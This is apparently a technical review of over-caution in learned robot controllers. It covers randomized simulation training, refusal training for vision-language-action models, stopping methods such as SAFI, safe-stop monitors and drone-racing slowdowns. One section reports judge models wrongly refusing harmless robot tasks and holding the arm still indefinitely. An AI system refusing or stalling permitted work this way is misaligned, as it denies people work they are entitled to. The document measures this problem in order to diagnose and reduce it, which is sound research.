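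Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a penalty on motion affects learning. A simulated three-fingered claw had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. It learned about equally well whether the reward was only the negative of the remaining angle or also included bonuses of 10 and 50 points close to the target. It learned more slowly when the researchers also subtracted a term for the speed of motion. They attribute this to the claw exploring less in order to avoid the penalty. When they trained real hands without the term, the hands still behaved safely.

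This evidence is about how fast the claw learned, not whether the finished policy hesitated. The closest measurement for a finished policy comes from Kiemel and Kröger's simulated KUKA arm, which moved at about half its possible speed under a gradual penalty.

### An early remark about cautious hands

Zhu and colleagues also made an early statement about over-caution in robot hands. They mainly studied training on the physical robot, where the claw learned to turn the valve in 7.4 hours, but for comparison they trained a policy in simulation and transferred it. The first drawback they list for this approach is that policies "can end up being overly conservative due to the randomization", which they say researchers in robust control have widely observed.

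They did not measure it. Their transfer experiment compared the valve-turning success of policies trained without randomization and policies trained with varied friction and motor position-controller settings. They found randomization crucial for effective transfer, so their data show only its benefit. Their success measure would also have missed a moderate slowdown. A trial counted as a success if the valve was within 20 degrees of the target for at least a fifth of the time, so a hand that took three-quarters of the trial to get there would still have passed.

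### Getting faster through simulation

A more recent study of a robot hand does report completion times on hardware. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) present a method called SCORE in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They put a four-fingered LEAP hand on a Franka arm and recorded 890 demonstrations in which a human operator remotely controlled the robot. The demonstrations covered eight tasks, including pinching a cube, screwing in a light bulb and pouring a ball from one cup into another. They then trained a base policy for each task to imitate these demonstrations.

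The base policy turns random numbers into actions that resemble those in the demonstrations, and different numbers give different actions. SCORE leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second network in simulation to choose the numbers that produce the most successful of the actions the base policy can already produce. The second network can also add a small correction. The training reward is for completing the task, with the same small penalties on joint speed and abrupt changes of action for every task.

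The method discounts later rewards, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, success after 100 steps is worth 37% of the full reward, and success after 63 steps is worth 53%.

On the real robot, average success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, and the robot succeeded in 36.8% fewer steps than with the base policy. A simpler method that could only make small corrections to the base policy's actions succeeded in 59.5% of trials and was 19.0% faster than the base policy.

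SCORE's speed-up shows that training in a heavily randomized simulator can make a real hand faster, at least when the starting point is slow and the reward favours speed. But Yu and colleagues measured the speed-up against imitation of human demonstrations, so it is not a measure of how much randomization slows a policy. They did not train SCORE with less randomization, which might have made the policy faster still.

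Most transfer studies find that robots do worse on hardware than in simulation, but SCORE often did better on hardware. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the extensive randomization in their simulator.

| Task | Real trials | Same range of starting positions in both? | Base policy, simulated | Base policy, real | SCORE, simulated | SCORE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle grasp | 24 | yes | 0.0% | 91.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
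| Cube pinch | 20 | yes | 2.2% | 30.0% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Soccer push | 15 | yes | 3.7% | 13.3% | 50.4% | 60.0% |
| Cup grasp | 15 | narrower on the robot | 3.8% | 46.7% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Light bulb | 8 | narrower on the robot | 0.0% | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Dish rack | 20 | narrower on the robot | 0.0% | 50.0% | 65.6% | 90.0% |
| Credit card | 10 | narrower on the robot | 4.7% | 10.0% | 82.2% | 80.0% |
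| Ball pour | 9 | narrower on the robot | 0.0% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 88.9% |

Randomized physics probably explains only part of why SCORE did better on the robot than in simulation. Its two largest gains, in the dish-rack and ball-pouring tasks, came where the researchers varied the starting positions less than in simulation. When the starting positions matched, SCORE did only 3 to 10 points better on the robot. But the base policy grasped the bottle in 91.7% of real trials and never in simulation, even with matching starting positions, so the simulator was harder than reality for that policy.

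If failures are heavily penalized, training in a simulator that is harder than reality can make a robot refuse a task it could do. Suppose a successful pour earned a one-time reward of 10 points and a spill lost 3. At the simulated success rate of 21.7%, a pour would lose 0.2 points on average, so a policy that could not improve on that rate would learn to keep the ball in the cup. At the real rate of 88.9%, a pour would earn 8.6 points on average. SCORE avoided this problem because its reward does not penalize failure, so attempting a pour is nearly always worthwhile.

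Leaving out such a penalty is reasonable for a plastic ball but would be reckless for a cup of hot coffee. Limiting the robot to actions like the demonstrated ones provides some protection. When the researchers trained the base policy further in simulation without that limit, it learned to strike the table with the hand to trap a ball. The resulting policy averaged 61.8% success in simulation and 17.8% on the robot.

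### What refusal means for a language-driven robot

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Such models can follow many instructions, some of which may be dangerous, so builders may want them to refuse those. Because the model outputs only actions, it can't refuse in writing as a chatbot can and has to respond with a movement, such as returning the arm to its resting position.

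*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether these models recognize danger. Each hazardous task has at least one harmless twin with the same layout and movements. For example, a robot might place a power bank on a tray in the harmless version and on a stove in the hazardous one. The researchers trained four models only on harmless demonstrations, then gave them both kinds of instruction in simulation.

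The four models mostly followed their instructions. As training raised π0's success rate on a harmless outlet-insertion task from 8% to 47%, its success rate on the hazardous version rose from 2% to 44%. A test early in training would have made π0 look safe only because it rarely succeeded at either task.

To separate clumsiness from refusal, Chen and colleagues recorded how far each trial got. They counted an "attempt" when the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, and a "commit" when the robot reached a position from which completion was imminent, such as holding a plug at the socket. On the harmless outlet task, π0 attempted the insertion in 93% of trials, committed in 78% and succeeded in 47%. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, attempted it in 69% and committed in only 15%.

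On video, many of these trials would presumably look like hovering or an abandoned insertion. But nobody had trained these models to refuse or penalized them for contact, so caution is an unlikely explanation. On the hazardous tasks, Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures that happened after the robot committed to acting to partial grasps and slipping objects. Failures near the socket are therefore not enough to show that a robot is overly cautious.

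### Refusal training on a physical arm

Chen and colleagues also tested π0 on a real Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and two cameras. The five families of tasks involved a baby (a soft mannequin), utensils near a power strip, fire, mixing substances, and valuables. Each family had two harmless instructions and one hazardous one. For safety, the researchers disconnected the power strip, used an unlit cigarette, and had a person stand by with an emergency stop.

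The researchers compared a model trained only on harmless demonstrations with one also trained on refusals. They ran 100 trials per instruction with each model, shifting the objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 15 degrees between trials. Each model had 1,000 harmless and 500 hazardous trials in total.

Refusal training cut completion of the hazardous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, or from 198 trials to 2. Overall success on the harmless tasks rose from 46.0% to 47.4%, although it fell in some task families. A general loss of skill therefore cannot explain the drop on hazardous tasks.

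The matched tasks are a demanding test of over-caution. If the model had learned to avoid power strips in general, for example, it should have succeeded less often on the harmless tasks in that family. With 1,000 trials per model, and assuming the trials are independent, an average drop in success of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The evidence is weaker for any one family, where each model had only 200 harmless trials and chance alone could produce a difference of almost 10 points.

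The average could still hide some over-caution. People who watched the videos labelled whether the arm had ignored the task, started it and stalled, or completed part of it, but Chen and colleagues report only success rates for the real arm. Both models failed more than half of the harmless trials, and some of those failures could be refusals. Refusal training also gave the model more examples of reaching towards objects, which may have improved its skill enough to offset some unnecessary refusals.

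The result is also weak evidence about transfer. In the simulated part of the study, a program generated the refusal examples, in which the arm began the task, approached the relevant area and then returned to its home position before committing. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the Franka's training data came from simulation or the real arm. Their test therefore shows that a physical arm can learn to refuse certain hazardous instructions without becoming more reluctant on average, but not that refusal learned in simulation carries over to hardware.

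### When a second model judges the instruction

Another way to make a robot refuse is to leave its policy unchanged and use a second model to check whether the task is dangerous. Chen and colleagues tried this with general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images and text. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. If it outputs "refuse", the system replaces the policy's action with a command to hold still.

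Judge models often mistook harmless tasks for dangerous ones. In simulated scenes, the larger judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrongly refused 13.8% of harmless cases and missed 16.7% of hazardous ones. Without the image, it wrongly refused 25.0% of harmless cases. A smaller judge given only the image refused everything. The larger judge's false-alarm rate was highest in fire-related scenes, where visible flames tended to trigger refusals, and it was also overcautious in scenes with a baby. But it consistently allowed the robot to throw a gold ring or an identity card into the bin.

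If such false alarms were spread evenly across tasks, a policy's success rate in harmless trials would fall from 47% to about 41%. But in simulated tests of whole tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the judge mostly did not interfere with harmless behaviour.

A false alarm could stop the robot permanently. The system queries the judge again about every 20 control steps, but the image stays nearly the same while the arm holds still. Since the researchers set the judge to give repeatable answers, it would probably refuse again. The safety filter in the wall example held its robot in place in a similar way.

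### Stopping a task that is already under way

A model that refuses a task at the start may still finish it if it takes over partway through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using a set of simulated tabletop tasks called LIBERO. They let the original model begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a version trained to suppress that task, either ten control steps after the gripper first received the command to close or halfway between that point and completion.

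One version, which had learned to return the arm home, never turned the stove on when it started the stove task from the beginning. It turned the stove on in 97.5% of trials when it took over early and in every trial when it took over halfway.

A trained model responds to the situation it sees. If it refuses at the start of a task, its gripper never reaches, for example, a stove knob, so training that covers only the start leaves its original skill almost intact in later situations.

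Liu and colleagues confirmed this by changing which moments of the demonstrations they used to teach the robot to hold still. When they used only moments before the gripper first closed, the model refused from the start but completed 99% to 100% of prohibited tasks after a handover. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole demonstration, completion after a handover fell to 0.6%.

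### Teaching a robot to hold still

State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI) uses this result. It keeps the images and instructions from demonstrations of the prohibited task but replaces the actions with holding still. The model predicts eight actions at a time. In all eight, the arm stays where it is and the gripper repeats its first command, so a gripper that was holding a bottle keeps holding it.

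The arm command for "no motion" is usually not zero, because the model works with rescaled numbers. If $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of a movement in the training data, the model represents no motion as

$$h = \frac{2\,(0 - q_{01})}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1$$

If a movement ranges from $-0.2$ to $0.6$, then $h$ is $-0.5$, and an output of zero would move the arm by 0.2.

Training minimizes the sum of two errors, one for imitating the holding examples and one for imitating the original demonstrations of permitted tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the holding examples, success on permitted tasks dropped to zero in both task groups they tested, presumably because the model had learned to hold still whatever the instruction.

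The table compares SAFI with several other methods on three groups of LIBERO tasks, which vary the goal, the position of the objects, or the objects themselves. One of these methods, NPO-RT, pushes the model away from the prohibited actions without teaching it an alternative.

| Model | Goal: prohibited task completed after handover | Goal: permitted tasks | Position: prohibited task completed after handover | Position: permitted tasks | Objects: prohibited task completed after handover | Objects: permitted tasks |
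|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.2% |
| NPO-RT | 32.9% | 98.1% | 45.4% | 96.9% | 17.3% | 92.8% |
| Return home | 33.3% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 91.9% | 1.4% | 77.2% |
| SAFI | 0.0% | 93.7% | 3.4% | 96.9% | 0.3% | 93.1% |

SAFI lowered success rates on the permitted tasks by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. This amounts to 14 additional failures in 990 trials, few enough that some may be due to chance. The position tasks are a good check for over-caution because they all require the robot to put a bowl on a plate and differ only in where the bowl starts. A model that had learned to stop whenever it held a bowl would have failed them.

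Returning home lowered success on the permitted object tasks by 17 points, so how much refusal hurts performance on permitted tasks depends a lot on how the designer teaches the robot to refuse. The researchers do not report how many of those failures were refusals and how many were mistakes.

In the position tasks, all of SAFI's remaining completions came from one task, which it finished in 27.5% of handovers made halfway through. The researchers trained each version once and tested only tasks where holding still was a suitable response. Some of the other versions left the task unfinished but dropped the object, so an unfinished task does not necessarily mean a safe stop.

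All of these tests were in simulation, and Liu and colleagues leave physical robots to future work. On hardware, an arm holding a bottle against gravity may drift if its position estimate is slightly wrong, and its camera images will differ from those in training. The small loss on permitted tasks could be larger on a physical robot, or the model could fail to recognize when it should stop.

### Pauses copied from people

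Robots can also learn to hold still from unintended pauses in human demonstrations. People hesitate, think or adjust their grip while the recording continues, and each pause becomes a training example in which the correct action is to do nothing. These examples are much like SAFI's deliberate holding examples.

Suppose an operator pauses for two seconds above a cube before reaching down, and the system records ten frames per second. From this position, the data contain 20 frames of standing still and one frame of moving. If the policy sees only the current frame, its behaviour depends on how it was trained:

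- A policy that minimizes the average absolute error learns the median action, which is to stand still, and never leaves.
- A policy that minimizes the average squared error learns the mean action, so it starts moving at about a twentieth of the normal speed.
- A policy that reproduces the whole range of demonstrated actions, like the base policies in SCORE, leaves with a probability of 1 in 21 at each step. It waits about two seconds on average, but 5% of the time it is still waiting after six seconds.

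A few pauses can outweigh many good demonstrations, because a robot that stands still produces many frames in one place. Suppose 10 of 100 demonstrations pause above the cube for 20 frames each, and all 100 move through that position in one frame. The data at that position then contain 200 stationary frames and 100 moving ones, so a policy that predicts the median action would still freeze.

Such a robot looks cautious, but it stops where the operators hesitated, whether or not there is any danger. The effect should also be limited to situations like those in which the operators paused. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, holding examples from the start of a task had little effect on what the model did later.

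The simplest remedy is to delete the idle frames before training. But the designer has to keep the frames in which the arm is still while the fingers are closing, or the robot may learn to lift before it has a firm grip. Predicting several actions at once also helps if the sequence extends past the pause. In the first example, the median policy would have to predict at least 11 actions at a time to include any movement, so the eight-action sequences in the LIBERO tests would be too short.

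Deleting idle frames does not fix demonstrations that are slow throughout. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations per task by guiding the robot's fingers by hand, and called them slow and suboptimal. They first trained the policy to imitate these demonstrations, then continued training it with a reward on the physical robot while still encouraging it to stay close to the demonstrated actions. This cut the learning time for the valve task from 7.4 to 3.0 hours. SCORE achieved its 36.8% reduction in steps with the same idea, but did the additional training in simulation.

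## Is the caution a safety margin or a failure of transfer?

When a robot gives up speed or leaves a task undone, the loss is worth accepting only if it buys safety. For that, four things must hold:

- The robot can actually meet the hazard in the place where it works.
- Moving slowly, or not at all, makes the harm less likely or less severe.
- The slow or stopped state is itself safe.
- No other available policy is equally safe and faster.

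Each of these can fail while the others hold, so they need separate checks.

### Can the hazard occur, and does slowness help?

Whether a hazard can occur depends on the workplace as much as on the robot. Some randomized Laikago policies gained tolerance to longer delays than the robot would encounter. Xie and colleagues also varied the simulated mass by 20%, although the manufacturer's figure for the body is typically less than 5% off. But a customer who straps parcels to the robot may change its mass by more than 20%, and then that range would be too narrow.

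Often only part of a slowdown is justified. In the stopping example, the robot learned to drive at 1.98 m/s on a floor where 3.43 m/s was safe. Suppose the floor is sometimes wet, which lowers its friction coefficient to 0.3, and the robot can't detect this. The highest safe speed on the wet floor is 2.43 m/s, so about 1 m/s of the slowdown is a safety margin and the remaining 0.45 m/s is over-conservatism.

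Slowness helps when the robot's own motion causes the harm, because a slower robot needs less distance to stop and hits with less energy. It can increase the risk when the danger comes from something else. Suppose a robot has to cross a lane 3 m wide where forklifts pass at random, once a minute on average. At 1 m/s the robot spends 3 seconds in the lane, and there is a 4.9% chance that a forklift arrives in that time. At half the speed the chance is 9.5%.

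### Is it safe to stop?

Industrial safety engineering mostly assumes that a machine without power is harmless. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how fixed arms and automated guided vehicles rely on this assumption. A protective stop cuts the power, the machine coasts to a standstill, and engineers can certify the mechanism under existing standards. But a humanoid that loses power falls over. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which it reaches only if its control policy keeps working. The paper finds no certified way to guarantee that yet, and calls this the "fail-passive gap".

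Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn the problem into a quantity that a robot can estimate while it works. They fix one emergency routine in advance, which brings the robot to a stand with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body. For any state $x$ of the robot, they define

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the routine reaches the stand in time, with no fall or forbidden contact} \mid x\big)$$

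The monitor uses a neural network to estimate whether the stopping routine will succeed from the robot's current state. The network is trained on the outcomes of running the routine on simulated robots from many different starting states. On a physical Unitree G1, the monitor triggers the routine whenever the estimate falls below a threshold $\alpha$, to stop the robot before it reaches a state where it can no longer stop.

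This threshold can make a robot over-cautious, and the researchers describe it as the setting that trades caution against efficiency. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a humanoid carrying a box has an estimate of 0.99 when it walks straight and 0.97 when it turns. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, it walks its whole route. With $\alpha$ at 0.98, it makes an emergency stop at every corner, although if someone had pressed the button there, the stop would have succeeded 97% of the time.

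A humanoid robot may have no safe way to stop upright when it is running fast or has both feet off the ground. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing an upright stop can then be worse than a controlled fall. Its system estimates whether the robot can still stop and, if not, switches to a policy that damps the fall. In simulation, the system achieved a 96.4% stop success rate over 179,650 starting states taken from motion-capture recordings, all unlike those in training.

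Drones have the same problem in a simpler form. A drone that cuts its motors 5 m up hits the ground at 9.9 m/s about a second later. It can hover instead, but hovering drains the battery, and a drained battery delivers less thrust. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) note in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* that a manoeuvre feasible early in a flight can become harder later. A drone may therefore be less able to fly through a gap after hovering in front of it for a minute.

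Whether caution makes an arm holding a bottle safer depends on whether its fingers keep their grip. Liu and colleagues counted physical incidents, such as dropped objects, when a modified model took over a prohibited task already under way. With the original model, incidents occurred in 12.1% of these handovers on average. One modified model, trained to move away from the prohibited actions while still imitating the permitted ones, cut completion of the prohibited tasks from 99.7% to 11.7%, but incidents rose to 27.5%.

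SAFI's holding response had no recorded incidents in the same tests, all simulated. Before training, Liu and colleagues checked that holding still was suitable by running a scripted hold from the states in which the model might take over. They kept only tasks where the hold prevented completion and caused no incident. Designers of other robots could use the same check, since it needs no learning. For example, it would rule out holding still for an arm that has a plastic bottle over a lit stove.

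### Is a faster policy just as safe?

Nobody can prove that no better policy exists, but a slowdown deserves more trust if engineers have searched seriously for a better policy and not found one.

The battery study by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues is such a challenge, and it was run on hardware. Their drone, a 38-gram Crazyflie, has a default limit on the thrust a policy may request. The limit is sensible because the same four motors lift the drone and keep it level, so a policy that uses all their power for lift leaves none for corrections. The researchers raised the limit by 25% and gave the policy a smoothed reading of the battery voltage as an additional input. They trained all their policies, including the ones with the default limit, in a simulator that modelled the battery.

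The average time for 20 laps of a race course fell from 106.22 to 95.24 seconds. A policy with the higher limit but no voltage reading took roughly 99.7 seconds, based on the researchers' report that the voltage reading saved 4.5%. So the higher limit saved about 6.5 seconds and the voltage reading about 4.5. The drone also flew more accurately in a separate test at a prescribed speed of 3.84 m/s around a circle, where its average distance from the intended path fell by 49%.

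*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar benefit without a voltage reading. Its racing drone estimates the highest speed its motors can still reach and changes its path as the battery runs down. In both cases the drone is cautious about a weak battery only when it has one, whereas a fixed limit is set for the worst case and applies from take-off.

A policy can also be slow because training never found the fast behaviour. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with large humanoids. Early in training, a robot learns by making random movements. In a light robot, these turn into small steps. A heavy robot needs stiff motor settings to hold itself up, and with those settings random movements quickly hit the motors' force limits, so the robot gets little useful experience even though it may be able to walk.

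Their remedy also works as a test. They trained a walking policy for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in an idealized simulator with no joint friction, delay or force limits. Then they trained a second policy to imitate its movements in an accurate simulator, and ran the second policy on the robot. If the second policy can follow the faster movements, the physics already allowed them, and the earlier slowness was neither a safety margin nor a failure of transfer.

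### Splitting the loss in two

To see where a robot lost its speed, compare it with a less cautious reference policy in simulation. Let $v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{sim}}$ be the reference policy's simulated speed, and let $v^{\text{sim}}$ and $v^{\text{real}}$ be the cautious policy's speeds in simulation and on the robot. Then

$$v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{sim}} - v^{\text{real}} = \underbrace{\big(v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{sim}} - v^{\text{sim}}\big)}_{\text{learned slowdown}} + \underbrace{\big(v^{\text{sim}} - v^{\text{real}}\big)}_{\text{transfer slowdown}}$$

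The Laikago's 0.2 m/s was all learned slowdown. The split is rarely that clean, and the most detailed figures come from drone racing.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, raced two quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch, around a figure-eight track with seven gates 1.5 m square. They measured each drone's physical parameters, such as thrust, drag and motor response. For each drone they trained four policies, one on the measured parameters and three with every parameter varied at random by up to 10%, 20% or 30% either way. They also trained one general policy over ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each policy made three 12-second flights, the first on a full battery and the third on a nearly empty one. They then repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions.

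The speeds for the 3-inch drone are in metres per second, averaged over the three flights and their simulated copies. The learned slowdown is relative to the 0% policy.

| Policy | Simulated speed | Real speed | Learned slowdown | Transfer slowdown | Gates, simulated | Gates, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.78 | 6.53 | reference | failed on hardware | 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 7.10 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
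| 20% | 7.56 | 6.55 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 30% | 6.86 | 6.36 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 41 | 37, 37, 37 |
| General | 8.59 | 6.36 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 42 | 31, 31, 31 |

The 30% policy and the general policy both flew at 6.36 m/s on the real drone, 2.4 m/s slower than the reference. The 30% policy lost about four-fifths of that 2.4 m/s during training, while the general policy lost more than nine-tenths of it in the transfer. They therefore need different fixes, even though their real speeds are the same. A narrower range might speed up the 30% policy. Fixing the general policy requires finding out what the real drone does that the simulated one doesn't.

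Average speed is a poor measure of racing performance, though. In 12 seconds both policies covered about 76 m, but the general policy passed only 31 gates, while the 30% policy passed 37 because it flew a tighter line. In simulation the 30% policy was 22% slower than the reference policy but passed only 11% fewer gates. It lost five gates in training and four in transfer, a much more even split than for speed.

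### Did the 30% policy's caution buy anything?

Some randomization was clearly necessary, since the policy trained without any left the course after a few gates. But the 10% and 30% policies both stayed on the course, and the 10% policy was 12% faster and passed one or two more gates per flight. The 30% policy's extra caution therefore needs a justification other than staying on the course.

As the battery drained, both policies lost 1.1% of their speed between the first flight and the third. The policy trained over wider variation therefore handled this real hazard no better than the other, although its training could be expected to help.

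In 1,000 simulated runs of each policy, the 10% policy crashed three times and the 30% policy never did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 30% policy's speed was at least more predictable, falling 7% from simulation to the real drone, compared with 16% for the 10% policy. That might matter to a planner who needs to know arrival times in advance, although the 10% policy was still faster on the real drone.

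The caution might help if the drone changes. For example, adding a camera that increases the weight by 20% would cut thrust per kilogram by 17%, which is outside the 10% policy's training range but inside the 30% policy's. Flying both policies with that camera would show whether the caution helps, but Ferede and colleagues did not report such a flight. The protection did not extend to a larger drone in their simulations, where the 3-inch drone's 30% policy crashed in 99.8% of runs on the 5-inch drone.

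Judging by these flights, the 30% policy was slower than it needed to be. The general policy also lost performance, but in return the same network could fly both drones.

### The larger drone

The 5-inch drone's results are harder to interpret.

| Policy | Simulated speed | Real speed | Learned slowdown | Transfer slowdown | Gates, simulated | Gates, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.32 | 7.28 | reference | failed on hardware | 59–60 | 8, 13, 8 |
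| 10% | 10.53 | 8.66 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 58 | 46, 47, 46 |
| 20% | 9.99 | 8.14 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 58 | 48, 49, 48 |
| 30% | 8.01 | 7.00 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 48 | 42, 42, 41 |
| General | 9.12 | 7.82 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 53 | 46, 46, 46 |

The 10% policy was the fastest and earned the most reward, but the 20% policy passed about two more gates per flight, so whether going from 10% to 20% hurt performance depends on the measure. The 30% policy did worst among the policies that stayed on the course. The general policy flew faster and passed more gates than the 30% policy, even though it had trained over much wider ranges.

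Most of the general policy's slowdown on the 5-inch drone also came from training, whereas on the 3-inch drone most of it came from transfer. This may be because the drones sit near opposite ends of the policy's training range. Training varied a thrust parameter between 10 and 30, and the value is 27.1 for the 5-inch drone and 14.3 for the 3-inch drone. A policy that has to work on weak drones will probably leave some of a strong drone's thrust unused. Similarly, the robot in the stopping example gave up the most speed on the floors with the most grip. So even for one policy, the split between learned and transfer slowdown can change with the machine it runs on.

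Another limit of the test is that the battery drained over the three flights, so they were not repeats of the same experiment. The researchers also describe only one policy for each setting, and a second training run with the same setting might have given a different speed. Such chance variation would explain why the 20% policy passed fewer gates than the 30% policy on the small drone. The simulated copies flew at almost the same speed all three times, so they evidently did not include the battery drain. But most of the transfer slowdown was already present on a full battery. The 10% policy on the 3-inch drone was 1.3 m/s slower than its simulated copy in the first flight and 1.4 m/s slower in the third.

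Even the reference policy flew slower than the drone could. Ferede and colleagues calculated a best possible lap of 1.07 seconds for the 5-inch model, ignoring drag. Their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in flight, and the researchers attribute most of the difference to paths that kept well away from the gate edges. When they forced the calculated path through the centres of the gates, the best possible lap rose to 1.53 seconds. Every policy in the tables, including the 0% one, is therefore somewhat cautious in a way that the learned slowdown doesn't include. The researchers suggest changing the reward so that the drone flies closer to the edges.

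### Finding the cause, cheapest test first

The following procedure puts the tests that need no retraining first.

The first step is to replay the hardware trial in simulation, starting from the position, speed and surroundings the robot logged just before it slowed or stopped. Sun, Pan and colleagues started their simulated emergency stops from states in the real robot's logs so that errors from earlier in the run would not affect the result. If the simulated robot also stops there, the policy probably learned to stop, but if it carries on, the cause is something on the real machine.

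It also helps to feed the recorded sensor readings to the network and check what it commands. If it commands forward motion where the robot stood still, a safety filter, a protective stop or motor friction held the robot back, and retraining the policy to be less cautious won't help.

A single replay may be a fluke, so the next step is to run the same policy many times in simulation and on the robot, together with a less cautious policy. If the less cautious policy slows down on hardware just as much, caution does not explain the slowdown. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) systematically compares runs of one policy in both places by scoring how much the behaviour differs, then adjusts the simulator to reduce the score. Morgenstein and colleagues point out that parameters fitted in one simulator may not give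 the same behaviour in another, so the choice of simulator also matters.

If the policy was trained under a cost budget, one test is to compare its cost on the robot with that budget. A cost above the budget means the policy isn't careful enough, however slow it looks. A cost far below the budget suggests there is room to speed up, but it takes many trials to be sure. If the budget allows a collision in one trial out of ten, a policy that uses all of it will still get through ten trials without a collision 35% of the time. It takes 29 clean trials in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

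If the designer used the Lagrangian method, the multiplier from simulation provides a second check, because it estimates how much reward a slightly looser budget would add. If it was close to zero at the end of training, the budget did not slow the policy, and loosening it won't help.

When the slowdown is learned, engineers can look for its cause by narrowing one randomized parameter at a time, retraining, and seeing which change restores the speed. The next question is whether the robot could ever meet the values that the narrower range leaves out. Each setting needs several training runs because results vary by chance, but training a walking robot in simulation can take only a couple of hours. The tests should use speeds near the robot's limits, where this kind of caution shows.

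One training parameter can mask how much another slows the robot. Suppose the slipperiest floors in training limit a robot to 1.98 m/s, and the heaviest payloads limit it to 2.1 m/s. Narrowing only the friction range gains 0.12 m/s and narrowing only the payload range gains nothing, so neither looks important. Only narrowing both shows how much they slow the robot together.

When the slowdown appears only on hardware, one test is to add the suspected noise or delay to the simulator and run the same policy there without retraining it. If the simulated robot hesitates as the real one did, the added noise or delay is enough to explain the hesitation. Pepper's oscillation at narrow entrances was an easy candidate for this test because Dugas and colleagues suspected inertia and sensor noise, and their simulator already had an option for realistic inertia and some maps with real sensor noise.

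Engineers can then fix the cause in the simulator or on the robot. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) uses recordings from the real robot to train a network that corrects the simulated motors, and argues that such accurate modelling reduces the need for randomization. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) changes the robot's low-level motor controller instead of the simulator, so that the real motors respond as the simulated ones did.

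Raising the reward for speed until the real robot moves fast enough can be dangerous. If the robot is slow because its motors respond late, a higher reward for speed produces a more aggressive policy without fixing the delay. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a study of legged robots, also criticizes adjusting rewards after each hardware trial as ad hoc and without clear structure.

### The earlier cases, sorted

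Few researchers have run all of these tests, so most of the verdicts below are provisional.

| Case | Verdict | Main reason | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR's race car | useful margin | stayed within its budget and overshot the goal less | a task that rewards only speed |
| SAFI's holding response | useful margin, in simulation | task unfinished and nothing dropped | tests on a physical arm |
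| Laikago's lower top speed | needless, learned in simulation | same loss in both places, for tolerance to a delay the robot doesn't have | repeated training runs, or a job with longer delays |
| Go1 trained with a cost budget | needless, learned in simulation | another system ran faster and collided less | a simpler robot that can't run several networks |
| 3-inch drone, 30% policy | mostly needless, learned in simulation | the 10% policy was faster and stayed on the course | flights with added weight or damage |
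| 3-inch drone, general policy | appears only on hardware | almost as fast as the reference in simulation | a gap that also appears in a better simulator |
| Race car trained without steering lag | appears only on hardware | began steering too late on the real track | little, since adding the lag made it faster |
| Pepper at narrow entrances | unresolved | hesitated on hardware, but similar policies got stuck in simulation too | a replay with inertia and noise |

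The table omits the Crazyflie's thrust limit because the drone's makers set it, and it did not come from training or transfer. Part of the limit turned out to be unnecessary once the policy received battery readings.

Pepper's caution is the hardest to classify. The policy had already learned some needless caution in simulation, where Dugas and colleagues had to put a boundary around the training area to stop it from avoiding all risk by driving around the outside of everything. On the real robot, the controller hesitated at entrances but also gave aggressive commands that made the motion jerky. Those commands are better explained by a policy that misjudges how the robot responds than by a careful one.

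### Whether to keep a margin that nobody can explain

If some slowness remains after all these tests and nobody knows what it protects against, there is a reasonable argument for leaving it alone. A list of hazards is never complete, and the slowness may protect against one that isn't on it.

Tests can't easily refute the claim that the caution is a worthwhile safety margin. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot makes 100 deliveries a day, that it would make 112 without the margin, and that a crash costs as much as 2,000 deliveries earn. The margin pays for itself if it prevents one crash every 167 days, or about one in every 18,700 of the faster robot's deliveries. A team would need about 56,000 deliveries without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the faster robot crashes less often than that.

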